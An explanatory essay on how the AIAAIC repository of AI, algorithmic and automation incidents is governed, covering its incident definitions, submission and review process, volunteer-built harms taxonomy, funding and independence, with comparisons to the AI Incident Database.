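# How AIAAIC is run: volunteers, editorial review, independence, funding and data licensing

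## What AIAAIC is and who runs it

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a small initiative that keeps a free public record of incidents and controversies involving these technologies. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019 and was still its managing editor in March 2025. Its main product is the AIAAIC Repository, a Google spreadsheet whose rows link to longer descriptions on AIAAIC's website. Volunteers contribute to the work, and academics use the entries as evidence of the harm automated systems do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) identified it as one of two prominent AI incident databases that still had active maintainers.

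The other is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate public collection that Sean McGregor started and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs. It records alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment involving AI systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database.

### A private project that went public

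AIAAIC began with a narrower purpose than it has now. According to its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it started in June 2019 as a "private, professional project" on the reputational risks of AI, roughly the ways a system can embarrass the organisation that uses it. The entry is undated. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, does not vet catalogue entries, so this one is best read as AIAAIC's account of itself.

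Two years later, Influence's *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021), an item for members of a British public relations institute, offered them AIAAIC's free library of more than 700 events and invited volunteers to add to it. By then AIAAIC was also arguing for openness about algorithms, on the ground that people should know when a system is assessing or nudging them and should be able to understand how it works. The same concern appears in its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies that secrecy about a system helped to cause.

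Outsiders have tended to treat the collection as Pownall's work alone. The data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine, quoted in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, names Pownall as the founder and nobody else. The AI Incident Database's *Travaux connexes*, the French version of its page on related projects, lists the collection under Pownall's name.

### What counts as an incident

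Each row of the spreadsheet describes one case under fixed headings. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists these as when and where the case happened, the sector, who built the system and who used it, what technology it ran on and for what purpose, what triggered the media coverage, and how transparent the system was. Further headings, which AIAAIC opens only to premium members, separate external harm, to individuals, society or the environment, from internal harm, to the reputation, operations, finances or legal position of the organisation involved. The internal harm headings seem to be left over from 2019, since a database meant only to record harm to victims would have little reason to log a company's bad press.

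AIAAIC also formally defines an incident as a sudden event, "known or unknown", that has become public, amounts to a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and causes or could cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition from AIAAIC's website as of June 2026.

The condition about harm is a recent addition. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues' *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quote an earlier definition that doesn't mention harm and describes the event as a "trigger". Under that wording, an embarrassing episode with no victim could qualify if it disrupted something and reached the public. Someone watching for corporate crises would define an incident this way, which fits the project's first purpose fairly well.

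Even the newer wording is broader than government definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has actually happened, whereas AIAAIC also includes events that could have caused harm but did not. *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece by Pownall and Kanayama (March 2025), complains that industry and academia keep confusing risks with harms, and insists that a harm is damage or loss that has already occurred. Readers who want only harms in Pownall's sense will have to filter AIAAIC's incidents.

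Agarwal and Nene, who work for Indian government institutions and wanted a common format for reporting failures in telecoms and energy networks, raise a different objection to the scope. They found an entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, and another about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. No AI application caused either, so in their view neither is an AI incident. This is plainly correct for anyone counting malfunctions, who has to remove such entries first. It is less persuasive as a criticism of AIAAIC, whose name includes controversies as well as incidents, because a dispute over pollution from an AI company's data centre is a controversy about AI on any ordinary reading. Still, somebody at AIAAIC has to decide what falls within the scope, and the definition leaves that person a lot of discretion.

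### How large it is, and why the counts disagree

The more than 700 events counted in August 2021 went back to 2012, so AIAAIC had added cases from several years before its own founding. Singer-Vine's undated description gives more than 1,000 entries and mentions GPT-4, so it was written no earlier than March 2023, when OpenAI released that model. By the middle of 2024 the total had passed 1,500 incidents and issues, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which Pownall wrote with members of AIAAIC's volunteer working group. The paper estimates that those cases were based on more than 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports. If the 2021 and 2024 figures are taken at face value, the repository grew by about 23 cases a month.

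Agarwal and Nene counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues as of September 2024. The incident count is about a third lower than the earlier figure of 1,500, mostly because that figure also included issues, which AIAAIC files as a separate type. Together, the two types total 1,420, still 80 fewer than the earlier figure.

Some of the remainder may come from entries that are neither incidents nor issues. Singer-Vine notes that the repository also covers systems, such as GPT-4, and datasets, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for face recognition research. The identification numbers are further evidence of this. Agarwal and Nene cite an entry numbered AIAAIC1724, some 300 higher than their own total. Entries about systems could account for some of the difference, as could entries that editors later merged or withdrew. Agarwal and Nene may also have looked up that entry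 some weeks after they took the count. The highest AIAAIC number in use is a poor guide to the size of the collection.

Comparing databases is even harder because "issue" has no standard definition. The AI Incident Database uses the word for an alleged harm that has not yet happened or been detected. AIAAIC's issues may not fit that definition, so a researcher who combines the two sets may be counting different things.

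*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026) gives the latest figure for AIAAIC alone, mentioning in passing that AIAAIC's scheme for classifying harms is based on more than 2,000 real-world incidents. This figure comes from outside AIAAIC and differs from the 1,500 given in the paper that introduced the scheme. The higher number presumably reflects the repository's later growth.

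A rough check against the AIID suggests that a total of 2,000 entries of all types is believable. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with what companies had told American investors about their risks, using AIAAIC's data from 8 September 2026. After merging duplicates, it counted 2,872 incidents since January 2016 from AIAAIC and the AIID combined. The AIID had grown from 759 incidents in September 2024 to 1,460 in the spring of 2026. If it kept up that rate, it would have held around 1,650 by September, leaving about 1,200 incidents that only AIAAIC had recorded. AIAAIC's total would also include the cases that appear in both databases. The repository was therefore supplying its larger-staffed readers with a good deal of material they could not have taken from the AIID.

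### A description is not a legal status

AIAAIC's description of itself has changed over the years. In August 2021 the wording was "independent, nonpartisan, non-profit initiative". A note of 2 March 2023 from Nexa (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, calls it an "independent, public interest resource". The repository's undated front sheet calls it an "independent, open, public interest initiative". All three descriptions include "independent", which the OECD catalogue explains as independence from government and industry. The later versions leave out "nonpartisan" and "non-profit", but that may not be significant, since these are one-line blurbs and whoever rewrote them may simply have preferred "public interest".

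None of the phrases specifies a legal form. "Non-profit" can describe a registered charity, a company limited by guarantee, or an informal group whose members take no profit. Abercrombie and colleagues place AIAAIC in Britain, where a company has to name its directors and file accounts on a public register, and a registered charity has to name its trustees. An unincorporated group usually has no such duties. In English law it also has no existence apart from its members, so particular people hold its contracts and any rights in its data.

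It is unclear which of these AIAAIC is, or whether it has a board or advisers. The front sheet lists no company or charity number and no directors, trustees or advisers, but that is weak evidence because the sheet is mostly a menu of links. A description of a board would naturally go on one of the linked pages, "How the AIAAIC Repository is managed".

AIAAIC has written rules for what goes into the repository. Its user guide includes the criteria it uses to review submissions, and a separate page lists classifications and definitions. Rules about who may change these, or who appoints the managing editor, would belong in a different kind of document.

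### Who decides

Two bylines provide the best evidence of who runs AIAAIC from day to day. The opinion piece of March 2025 identifies Pownall as founder and managing editor, and his co-author Maki Kanayama as a contributor to AIAAIC and a privacy counsel. The paper on the harms taxonomy has sixteen authors. Pownall is the only one who lists AIAAIC as his affiliation, while the other fifteen list a university, a company or a government department, among them Volkswagen and India's Department of Telecommunications. Everyone but Pownall in the two bylines works elsewhere and contributes to AIAAIC on the side.

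Pownall shares some authority. The volunteers who wrote the taxonomy described their group as independent and worked by rough consensus, meaning they had to address objections but did not count votes. However, they were responsible only for classifying harms. Pownall is the only person who appears with an editor's title, so he very probably makes the editorial decisions, such as whether to accept a submission, correct an entry or include a polluting data centre in the collection. He may delegate more of these decisions than his title suggests.

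A company that objects to an entry about itself can write to AIAAIC, which invites complaints on its front sheet. If the managing editor approved the entry and also handles the complaint, the company is asking him to overrule himself. He is also the founder, so it is unclear who else at AIAAIC could overrule him. At many newspapers, the company could appeal to a publisher or an outside complaints body. It might also object that the editor has published views about firms like it, since Pownall and Kanayama wrote that a focus on risk lets corporations deflect accountability for the damage their systems do now. Even someone who agrees with them might want another person to review the entry. Entries link to their sources, so anyone can check a description against the reports behind it. This is the main protection for an entry's subject at present, but it helps less with complaints about selection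 or tone than with errors of fact.

Having one person in both roles also makes succession difficult. The data would probably survive Pownall's departure, because AIAAIC permits copying, tells users to make their own copy of the spreadsheet if they want to filter it, and has supplied several research groups that now hold their own versions. Someone could continue from one of those copies immediately, but they would not have the website, the submission form or the accounts that control them unless Pownall had arranged to hand these over. They would also have to work out how he had been applying a definition that leaves so much to judgement. The harm data is more at risk because only premium members can see it, so fewer copies probably exist.

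## From a submitted report to a published entry

The public can submit reports to AIAAIC through a Google Form with ten fields, of which only the name of the system is optional. Submitters must give an email address and their real first and last name. They must also describe briefly what happened and say when it happened or escalated, where it started and spread, what its actual or potential impact was and on which organisations, which organisations developed, operated or deployed the system, and what issue it raises. Finally, they must provide links to "high quality, trusted" coverage or research. Someone refused a loan by a bank may not know whose software made the decision, but can still answer the question about organisations by naming the bank. AIAAIC promises to handle all reports "in strict confidence".

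Entry AIAAIC1449, for example, concerns what Adobe used to train Firefly, its image generator. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found it by filtering the spreadsheet for cases from 2024 whose country was "Global". The case may have come in through the form, or somebody at AIAAIC may have read about it in the news. A member of the public could have filled in most of the form's fields easily. They would have needed their own wording for the issue, since AIAAIC's examples range from transparency to disinformation but don't mention training data or copyright.

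### Review

AIAAIC reviews each submission against the criteria in its user guide. The submission form doesn't name a reviewer or give a deadline. Pownall probably makes the decision, though a contributor could do the first reading. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes AIAAIC as manually curated, whereas the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor builds its records from clusters of news stories.

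The Adobe entry gives a rough upper limit on how long this process takes. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counted AIAAIC's incidents on 5 May 2024. If it drew its sample at about the same time, AIAAIC published the Adobe entry within four months of the event. The evidence for the AI Incident Database is slightly better. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari checked its review queue about two weeks after using the database in a class, and most of the full reports there were one to two weeks old. Those reports were still waiting, so the whole process took longer than that. The students had already asked for faster reviews.

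AIAAIC and the AIID probably differ less in their sources than Abercrombie and colleagues suggest. They write that the AIID takes reports based on media coverage, while AIAAIC also accepts legal dockets, research reports and other materials. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), an account by people who run the AIID, lists legal allegations and other public disclosures among the AIID's sources.

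### Writing and classifying the entry

Once AIAAIC accepts a report, Pownall or a contributor adds it as a row in the spreadsheet and writes a longer description for the website. The web page lists entries by the year AIAAIC added them, according to AIAAIC's own text, reposted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The spreadsheet also has a heading for the year the event occurred. Anyone charting a trend needs the year of the event, because a year with many entries on the web page may only mean that volunteers were catching up on old cases.

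The database row holds less detail than the submission form collects. In *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), Turri and Dzombak compared the headings of several databases. AIAAIC recorded a year and one or more countries, while the AIID recorded beginning and ending dates and a location. A submitter's account of how the Firefly dispute started and spread would therefore be reduced to "2024" and "Global", and the rest would have to go in the description.

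Harm is harder to classify. Under the harms taxonomy that AIAAIC's volunteers published in 2024, a harm is "actual" when public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, and "potential" when they suggest that it is reasonably likely. This is realistic for volunteers because they don't have to investigate anything, but it makes the label depend on how a journalist phrased the story. If one article reports that artists have lost control of their work and another says only that they fear it, the same training practice could be labelled an actual or a potential harm. Abercrombie and colleagues still described classifying incoming incidents as a future plan, so older entries may follow different rules.

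The form has no field for amending an existing entry, so a request for a correction presumably goes to AIAAIC's contact for complaints. The form includes the submitter's email address, so the reviewer can write back, but it has no field for a contact at the company involved. If AIAAIC gives companies a chance to comment before it publishes, it must find the right person itself.

### Who does the work

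AIAAIC appealed for volunteers in August 2021. According to Influence, it wanted people "passionate about advancing the cause of AI and algorithmic transparency and openness" to add to the repository, research trends and good practice in transparency, and make the case to opinion-formers and decision-makers, which is campaigning. This is not improper, but the appeal was likely to attract people who already thought companies too secretive, and some of them would then be describing those companies' failures. That risk of bias is a better reason to have a second reader than any doubt about volunteers' competence. AIAAIC still recruits through a "Volunteer" link on the repository's front sheet.

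It is unclear how many people write entries, what training they get or who checks their drafts. The harms taxonomy is much better documented, with named authors and a long list of acknowledgements, but its working group had a different job, so its members' backgrounds don't show who writes the entries. Maki Kanayama is one of the few people publicly identified as a contributor, but the byline gives no details of the contribution.

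The repository's size is poor evidence that AIAAIC has many contributors. Between 2021 and 2024 it grew by roughly one case per working day, and the estimate of 10,000 reports behind 1,500 cases works out to six or seven reports per case. If reading those reports and writing the entry takes two or three hours, the work would fill about a third of one person's working week, so a few volunteers, or Pownall alone, could do it. A routine second review of every entry would add noticeably to the workload.

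Individual credit is also hard to find. The spreadsheet headings that Agarwal and Nene list don't include one for the entry's author, and AIAAIC can't name submitters without their consent because it promises them confidentiality. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is more open. Paeth and colleagues count 96 named submitters, and the database has published interviews with its editors, including Khoa Lam, a senior editor who joined the staff in May 2022. Another editor says the job is slow partly because a report may give one example of a harmed person and only allude to the others, so the editor has to do a lot of research to find out what happened.

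### Did students write for it?

Abercrombie and colleagues mention teachers and academics who use the repository in education, and cite a case study by two librarians, Bussell and Larson (2023), in support. *Scaffolding the Open* describes how the librarians redesigned an international information literacy course so that students published their own work. The students annotated their readings together and wrote about global news media, censorship, misinformation and digital divides using Pressbooks, an online publishing tool. Each student could license the work openly, share it while keeping the copyright, or hide it from the public.

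None of this involved writing for AIAAIC. The students' work went into Pressbooks, and the course summary doesn't mention the repository. Judging by what the taxonomy paper cites the course for, it most likely used AIAAIC's entries as teaching material. Academics' clearest contribution to AIAAIC is to the harms taxonomy. If students anywhere have written entries, their work would be hard to trace because entries have no bylines.

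### The effect of requiring a name and a link

An employee who knows about a harmful system may not want to give a stranger their real name, as the form requires. AIAAIC promises confidentiality, but that helps only if the employee trusts it to keep the promise. The requirement also does little to prevent abuse, since the form doesn't ask for proof of identity and a malicious person can type any name.

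But the compulsory links matter far more than the name field. Even if AIAAIC dropped that field, an employee with unpublished documents couldn't complete the form properly, because there would be no coverage to link to. That person needs a journalist, a regulator or a lawyer first. The name requirement deters a smaller group, people who know of something already public that AIAAIC has missed, and they could ask a friend to submit it. Making names optional would be reasonable, but I don't expect it would bring in many hidden cases.

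The larger problem with relying on published sources is that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures, so the repository depends on what reporters, researchers and courts happen to uncover. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* names reporting bias as a limitation of all research based on such collections. A dispute about Adobe's training data gets news coverage because the company is well known, but the same practice at an obscure supplier might never be reported, leaving no link to submit through the form.

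Measuring this bias in AIAAIC would take some work because the database has no field for the websites that supply its reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, in the version printed in *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024*, ranked the main source websites for the AIID but could not do so for AIAAIC. The effect can be large. Kumar and colleagues' registry holds 487 records of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents, which are programs that act through tools and delegated authority. In their main sample, 24% of the records involved actual harm. That share rose to 31% without the largest single source and to 40% without the ten largest. A researcher could run a similar test on AIAAIC by collecting the links from its entries, much as Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari did for about 450 AIID incidents.

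### Problems the AIID's editors report

The AIID's experience is useful here because AIAAIC's editors will meet the same kinds of cases, though they may handle them differently. *From Incidents to Insights* analysed only the AIID but considered it representative of the core data in both databases. The two also share some history. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor thanked Pownall, among others, for collecting many of the AIID's early incidents.

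Some cases have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for parents whose children went into foster care. An editor must also decide whether to record one incident or a separate one for each family. AIAAIC's year heading avoids arguments over exact dates, but AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which is a poor fit for a scandal like this.

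Repeated incidents are also hard to count. The same translation system can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and reports of car crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. The AIID uses the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already recorded. However AIAAIC handles such cases, a row in its spreadsheet may represent one victim or thousands, so the number of rows doesn't measure the amount of harm.

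Harm to society as a whole is even harder to identify. In one AIID incident, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm, but they include such cases anyway. Deciding to include them should be easier for AIAAIC, which also collects controversies, but it would still have to decide whether the harm was actual or potential.

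The AIID has had trouble with borderline submissions too. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report that a backlog of "issues" built up in its review queue because they didn't meet the criteria for incidents. AIAAIC also has a category for issues, which may spare it that backlog.

No editor can eliminate the problem of missing facts. Public reports often leave out how a system worked or how many people it affected, and sometimes the company doesn't know either. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the core editing method of the AI Incident Database did not explicitly address this uncertainty, although one of its optional classification schemes marked facts as known or potential. The second version of the database's editorial guide requires editors to briefly record any uncertainty that a colleague could not reconstruct, and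 to consult the detailed rules when, for example, a date is disputed, responsibility is contested, a source is incomplete or the material might name a child.

Kumar and colleagues are stricter about evidence. They admit a record only if it has a working source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent. AIAAIC may not have enough volunteers to check everything twice, but it could ask each contributor to paste in the sentence that supports the main allegation. That would take a minute or two and would give the managing editor, and any company that complained, a specific passage to check.

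## How volunteers wrote the harms taxonomy

The volunteer group that wrote AIAAIC's harms taxonomy started in June 2023, and more than 25 people answered its open call, according to the group's 2024 paper. They took part in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers, and met at least every two weeks.

### How the group settled disagreements

The group borrowed its decision rule, rough consensus, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under this rule, a group has to answer every objection but can go ahead without satisfying the person who raised it. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, explains the rule and sets out principles, but is not itself a standard.

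In one of Resnick's examples, a group is choosing between two protocols, X and Y. An engineer objects that X is a hack and that Y is cleaner and easier to code. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of code similar to X, and an untested protocol might not work with other people's systems. Although the engineer is still unhappy, the chair can declare rough consensus for X, as long as the group really considered the objection and had a reason for going ahead.

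A volunteer working on the taxonomy might have objected, for instance, that "personal health deterioration" and "damage to public health" overlap. In the paper, the first concerns individuals and the second groups or communities. The group could keep both categories even if the volunteer still wanted a single one.

In Resnick's account, a decision depends on whether the group has dealt with valid objections, not on how many people are on each side. A valid objection that nobody has answered still holds if a hundred people support the decision, and newcomers can't block a decision by repeating an objection the group has already dealt with, even if there are a hundred of them. This suits a group that recruits through an open call, because nobody can win an argument by signing up friends.

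The weakness is that someone has to judge when the group has answered an objection. At the IETF a chair does this, and participants can appeal the chair's decision. It is unclear who declared consensus in AIAAIC's group, or whether volunteers could appeal. If Pownall declared it, the volunteers had less say in the final decision than in the discussion.

Resnick also warns against horse-trading, in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals and the group adopts both. A list of harms is probably more vulnerable to this than a protocol, since an extra category causes almost no trouble when it is added. The finished taxonomy includes both "increased competition", meaning the unethical use of technology to gain market share, and "monopolisation". Horse-trading would produce this kind of overlap, though the group may have had a good reason to keep both.

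### From a survey to test annotation

The group first surveyed about 50 users of the repository, then reviewed existing taxonomies and asked experts to comment. The survey was a sensible way to learn what current users needed, but people who already use an incident database don't represent the general public well, and the taxonomy is meant to serve both.

From February to April 2024, the volunteers tested their draft on incidents from the repository in nine rounds. Each annotator used drop-down menus that showed the definitions to choose the harms that seemed to apply. The group then looked for incidents that people had classified differently, collected comments on the definitions and revised them before the next round. Its members built an open-source tool for this, which drew a Sankey diagram for each incident, with bands showing how the annotators' answers divided among the categories.

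These rounds of test annotation gave the group better evidence than opinion. When two people read the same definition and labeled the same incident differently, the definition probably needed work, even if many members liked it. The IETF's motto similarly pairs rough consensus with "running code", because a working program is better evidence than a design on paper.

The volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, or about 26 per incident. One person could attach several harms to an incident, so probably far fewer than 26 people read each one. The test covered less than 3% of the repository at the time, so some less common harms, such as "excessive landfill", may hardly have come up.

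### Measuring agreement

The tool also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard score for how far annotators agree once luck is taken into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the annotators agreed no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators label four incidents. Both call the first two physical harm and the third financial harm, but one calls the fourth physical and the other calls it financial. They disagree on one incident in four, so observed disagreement is 0.25. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two of the eight labels (five physical, three financial), drawn at random, differ. That probability is 30/56, or about 0.54. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.53.

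That score is low for two people who agreed three times out of four because much of their agreement could have been luck. With only two labels in use, pairs drawn at random from the pool would match 46% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.8 and to treat anything below about 0.67 as too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

The paper does not report the group's own alpha scores. It describes alpha as a "clear KPI" (key performance indicator) and predicts that the average will rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves, but never reach it. The omission matters because the group had the figures, and other researchers could have used even a low score to see which labels to treat with caution.

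A rising score would also have been hard to interpret. The annotators were part of the group revising the definitions, so they could have come to agree more simply by learning how their colleagues thought. Merging two categories that people often confused would raise the score too, even if it didn't make the taxonomy more useful. And because annotators could choose several harms per incident, alpha depends on how much disagreement is counted when, for example, one annotator picks privacy loss and discrimination and another picks only privacy loss.

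### Nine types and 69 specific harms

The published taxonomy has two levels, broad harm types and the specific harms within them. Annotators can label an incident at either level and apply as many labels as necessary.

| Harm type | Specific harms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation or identity theft |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation |
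| Financial and business | 7 | Livelihood loss |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Privacy loss |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference |
| Environmental | 8 | Excessive water consumption |

The dispute about what Adobe used to train Firefly would fit "IP/copyright loss", which the taxonomy puts under autonomy. This placement is defensible because artists lose control over their work, but many readers would look under financial harm first. An outsider using the drop-down menus might well choose differently from a member who had attended the discussion.

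The taxonomy also moves AIAAIC further from its original interest in corporate embarrassment. It defines harm as damage to "third-parties", and counts an organisation's loss of trust only when the change in how people see it is misleading or unfair. If a bank lost customers because its lending system discriminated, the people it refused would therefore be victims, but the bank would not.

The paper compares the taxonomy with eight others, including those of the OECD, Microsoft and Sony, to show how broad it is. AIAAIC's covers all nine types of harm, and the closest of the others covers eight. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checklist is AIAAIC's own nine types. A fairer test would take incidents the group had never seen and count the harms each taxonomy didn't cover.

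### How open was the group?

The group describes itself as multidisciplinary and international, with members from journalism, law, sociology, user experience and computer science, and says it took no money from companies or governments. The open call and the decision rule support its claim to openness. Most of the paper's authors come from universities, but they also thank 22 other people for contributing to discussions, so the author list probably understates how varied the participants were.

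The testing was less open than the recruitment. The paper's section on limitations says that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy, although its summary refers to "crowdsourced annotation testing", which suggests that outsiders took part. The taxonomy is meant for campaigners, journalists and members of the public reporting their own experiences, and the tests could not show whether any of them would understand it. Asking 20 strangers to label ten incidents would have been an easy way to find out.

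The paper also presents volunteering as an ethical advantage, contrasting it with the way technology companies exploit gig workers to label harmful content. Nobody exploited AIAAIC's volunteers in that way, but unpaid work favours people who can afford to do it. For academics, a year of fortnightly meetings can lead to a publication that counts towards their job. A freelance journalist or a campaigner at a small charity gains much less from it, which may be one reason why many of the authors work at universities.

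The volunteers estimate that the taxonomy took hundreds of person-hours, and they warn that this "may not be sustainable in the long term". The estimate is plausible, because if ten people met for an hour every fortnight for a year, the meetings alone would take 260 person-hours.

Applying the taxonomy could take far more work than writing it did. At the test rounds' rate of annotations per case, labelling the 1,500 cases then in the repository would have required about 38,000 annotations. Having only one person label each case would greatly reduce that number, but AIAAIC could not then measure agreement between annotators. The obvious compromise is to have one person label every case and a second label a random sample, say one in 20.

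### After the first version

The volunteers called the 2024 taxonomy a first version. They planned to extend it from harms to causes and risks, and to turn the annotation tool into a citizen science project in which the public would help classify incidents. It is unclear whether they have done either or released a later version.

The evidence on whether AIAAIC has adopted the taxonomy in the repository is only indirect. The spreadsheet headings that Agarwal and Nene listed alongside their September 2024 counts had only three divisions for external harm, far fewer than the taxonomy's nine types. Editors could still have used the new labels within those columns, and the taxonomy paper had come out only that year. The taxonomy may have influenced AIAAIC's definition of an incident more, since AIAAIC later added a condition about harm that matches the taxonomy's distinction between actual and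 potential harm.

In their March 2025 opinion piece, Pownall and Kanayama complained that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review prepared for that year's AI summit in Paris, had described AIAAIC's taxonomy as a taxonomy of hazards, meaning future threats. Their complaint is fair, since most of the categories are kinds of damage. But the mistake is understandable, because the taxonomy also lets annotators record potential harms that nobody has yet suffered.

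The taxonomy also falls short of the standard that Pownall and Kanayama apply to other people's work. They criticise a 2023 paper for listing security breaches as a harm, arguing that a breach can cause harm but isn't inherently harmful. AIAAIC lists "over-reliance" as a harm, but by the same reasoning it is a cause of harm, since AIAAIC defines it as an excessive belief in a technology that results in addiction, anxiety and other problems.

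Other researchers have used AIAAIC's data without adopting its taxonomy. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) took 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the repository and built a new taxonomy from them. This was hardly a rejection of the volunteers' taxonomy, because the paper classifies causes, the organisations responsible and how each incident came to light, and the volunteers had left causes for later. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* is a closer comparison because it classifies harms. It cites the volunteers' work as a precedent for using public incidents as evidence, but for its own 499 incidents it revised earlier harm taxonomies instead of using one unchanged.

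The AI Incident Database would be a natural place to host the taxonomy as well, since it accepts classification schemes from outside organisations if they are good and complete enough. In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues listed the schemes it hosts: a harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre; a scheme covering systems' goals, methods and failures; and two taxonomies from MIT. AIAAIC's was not among them, and their survey of the main incident taxonomies doesn't discuss it either. They also report that nobody has applied any of the hosted schemes to the whole database, so if AIAAIC has not finished labelling its own entries, it is in the same position as this better-staffed project.

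Further revision could make old and new records impossible to compare. Sidhu and colleagues ask how a set of categories can keep up with technology without causing this problem. AIAAIC's volunteers chose flexibility, arguing that a taxonomy of harms from new technology cannot be as stable as one of plants and animals. That is reasonable, but each label should then include the version of the taxonomy used to assign it. Otherwise, an apparent rise in a harm between 2024 and 2026 could simply reflect a new definition.

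It is unclear whether the working group still met in 2025 or 2026. Pownall and Kanayama credit their research on other taxonomies to AIAAIC and don't mention the group. If it has stopped meeting, Pownall presumably has to make those revisions to the definitions.

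## Funding, independence and the terms for reusing the data

Paid staff could keep the definitions up to date, but it is unclear whether AIAAIC has any income to pay them. On the repository's undated front sheet, AIAAIC invites people to subscribe, volunteer or become a partner, and the sheet has no donation link. Partners may give money or may only supply data and publicity, and subscribing may only mean getting a newsletter.

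Premium membership is the most likely source of income, though AIAAIC may not charge for it. The front sheet offers only premium members "(Free) access" to impact data and topic collections. "Free" seems to mean that members pay nothing extra, but membership itself may have a price. If it does, AIAAIC's income comes from its heaviest users, some of which may be companies. In 2021 Influence listed "several household name multinationals" among the repository's users.

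It is also unclear whether AIAAIC publishes accounts or has a policy on whose money it will accept. A policy would be useful even if AIAAIC has no donors, because the project probably costs so little to run that a small gift could give the donor a lot of influence. Writing the entries takes perhaps a third of one person's working week. At a full-time salary of £36,000, that would cost £12,000 a year. A company that gave £10,000 would cover most of that, and AIAAIC would find the money hard to give up.

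Google gives AIAAIC a small amount of help by hosting its spreadsheet and submission form. This slightly conflicts with AIAAIC's claim in the OECD catalogue to be independent of industry. But the dependence is weak, because anyone can move a spreadsheet to another host in an afternoon.

### The taxonomy's authors and their employers

AIAAIC's clearest statement about funding applies only to its harms taxonomy, not to its repository. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the taxonomy was developed independently of financial support from companies or governments. A few lines later they made the narrower claim that the process had received no money from big technology companies and was "therefore relatively independent" of the conflicts of interest such money can create.

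They cite two works to explain why this matters. Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compares technology companies' influence on universities with the tobacco industry's. As Abercrombie and colleagues summarise it, projects these companies fund can lean towards favourable findings and play down risks. Goldenfein and Mann's *Tech money in civil society* (2023) raises a similar concern about digital rights groups, which get a disproportionate share of their funding from big technology companies.

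A funder can have this effect without asking for anything. Researchers who want a grant renewed can guess which findings would be unwelcome, and a company can fund people who already like its products. In a list of harms, the bias would probably show up as missing categories or very narrow definitions.

If grant money can influence researchers, so can a salary. Djalel Benbouzid, one of the taxonomy's authors, works in Volkswagen's machine learning lab, and Jyoti Prajapati works for India's Department of Telecommunications. A carmaker has an interest in how people classify crashes, and a government has an interest in how they classify surveillance and limits on speech. The group says everyone took part in a personal capacity, but the authors could still have lost their jobs.

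The taxonomy itself is better evidence, because it includes bodily injury, loss of life and property damage, which a carmaker would have most reason to leave out. It also includes the loss of free expression, due process and free elections, any of which could embarrass a government. Benbouzid had already co-written a 2023 study of 125 AI incidents in five sectors, including the car industry. One employee would also have had trouble quietly removing a category, because the group worked by rough consensus. The two employers probably had little effect on the taxonomy.

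Unpaid work can also receive undisclosed help in kind. If the academics did any of the work during paid hours, their universities contributed to it, and so did any government that funds those universities. The claim about financial support could still be literally true. Readers would have learned more from a line by each author about employment, grants and shareholdings than from a general claim of independence.

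### Pownall's other work

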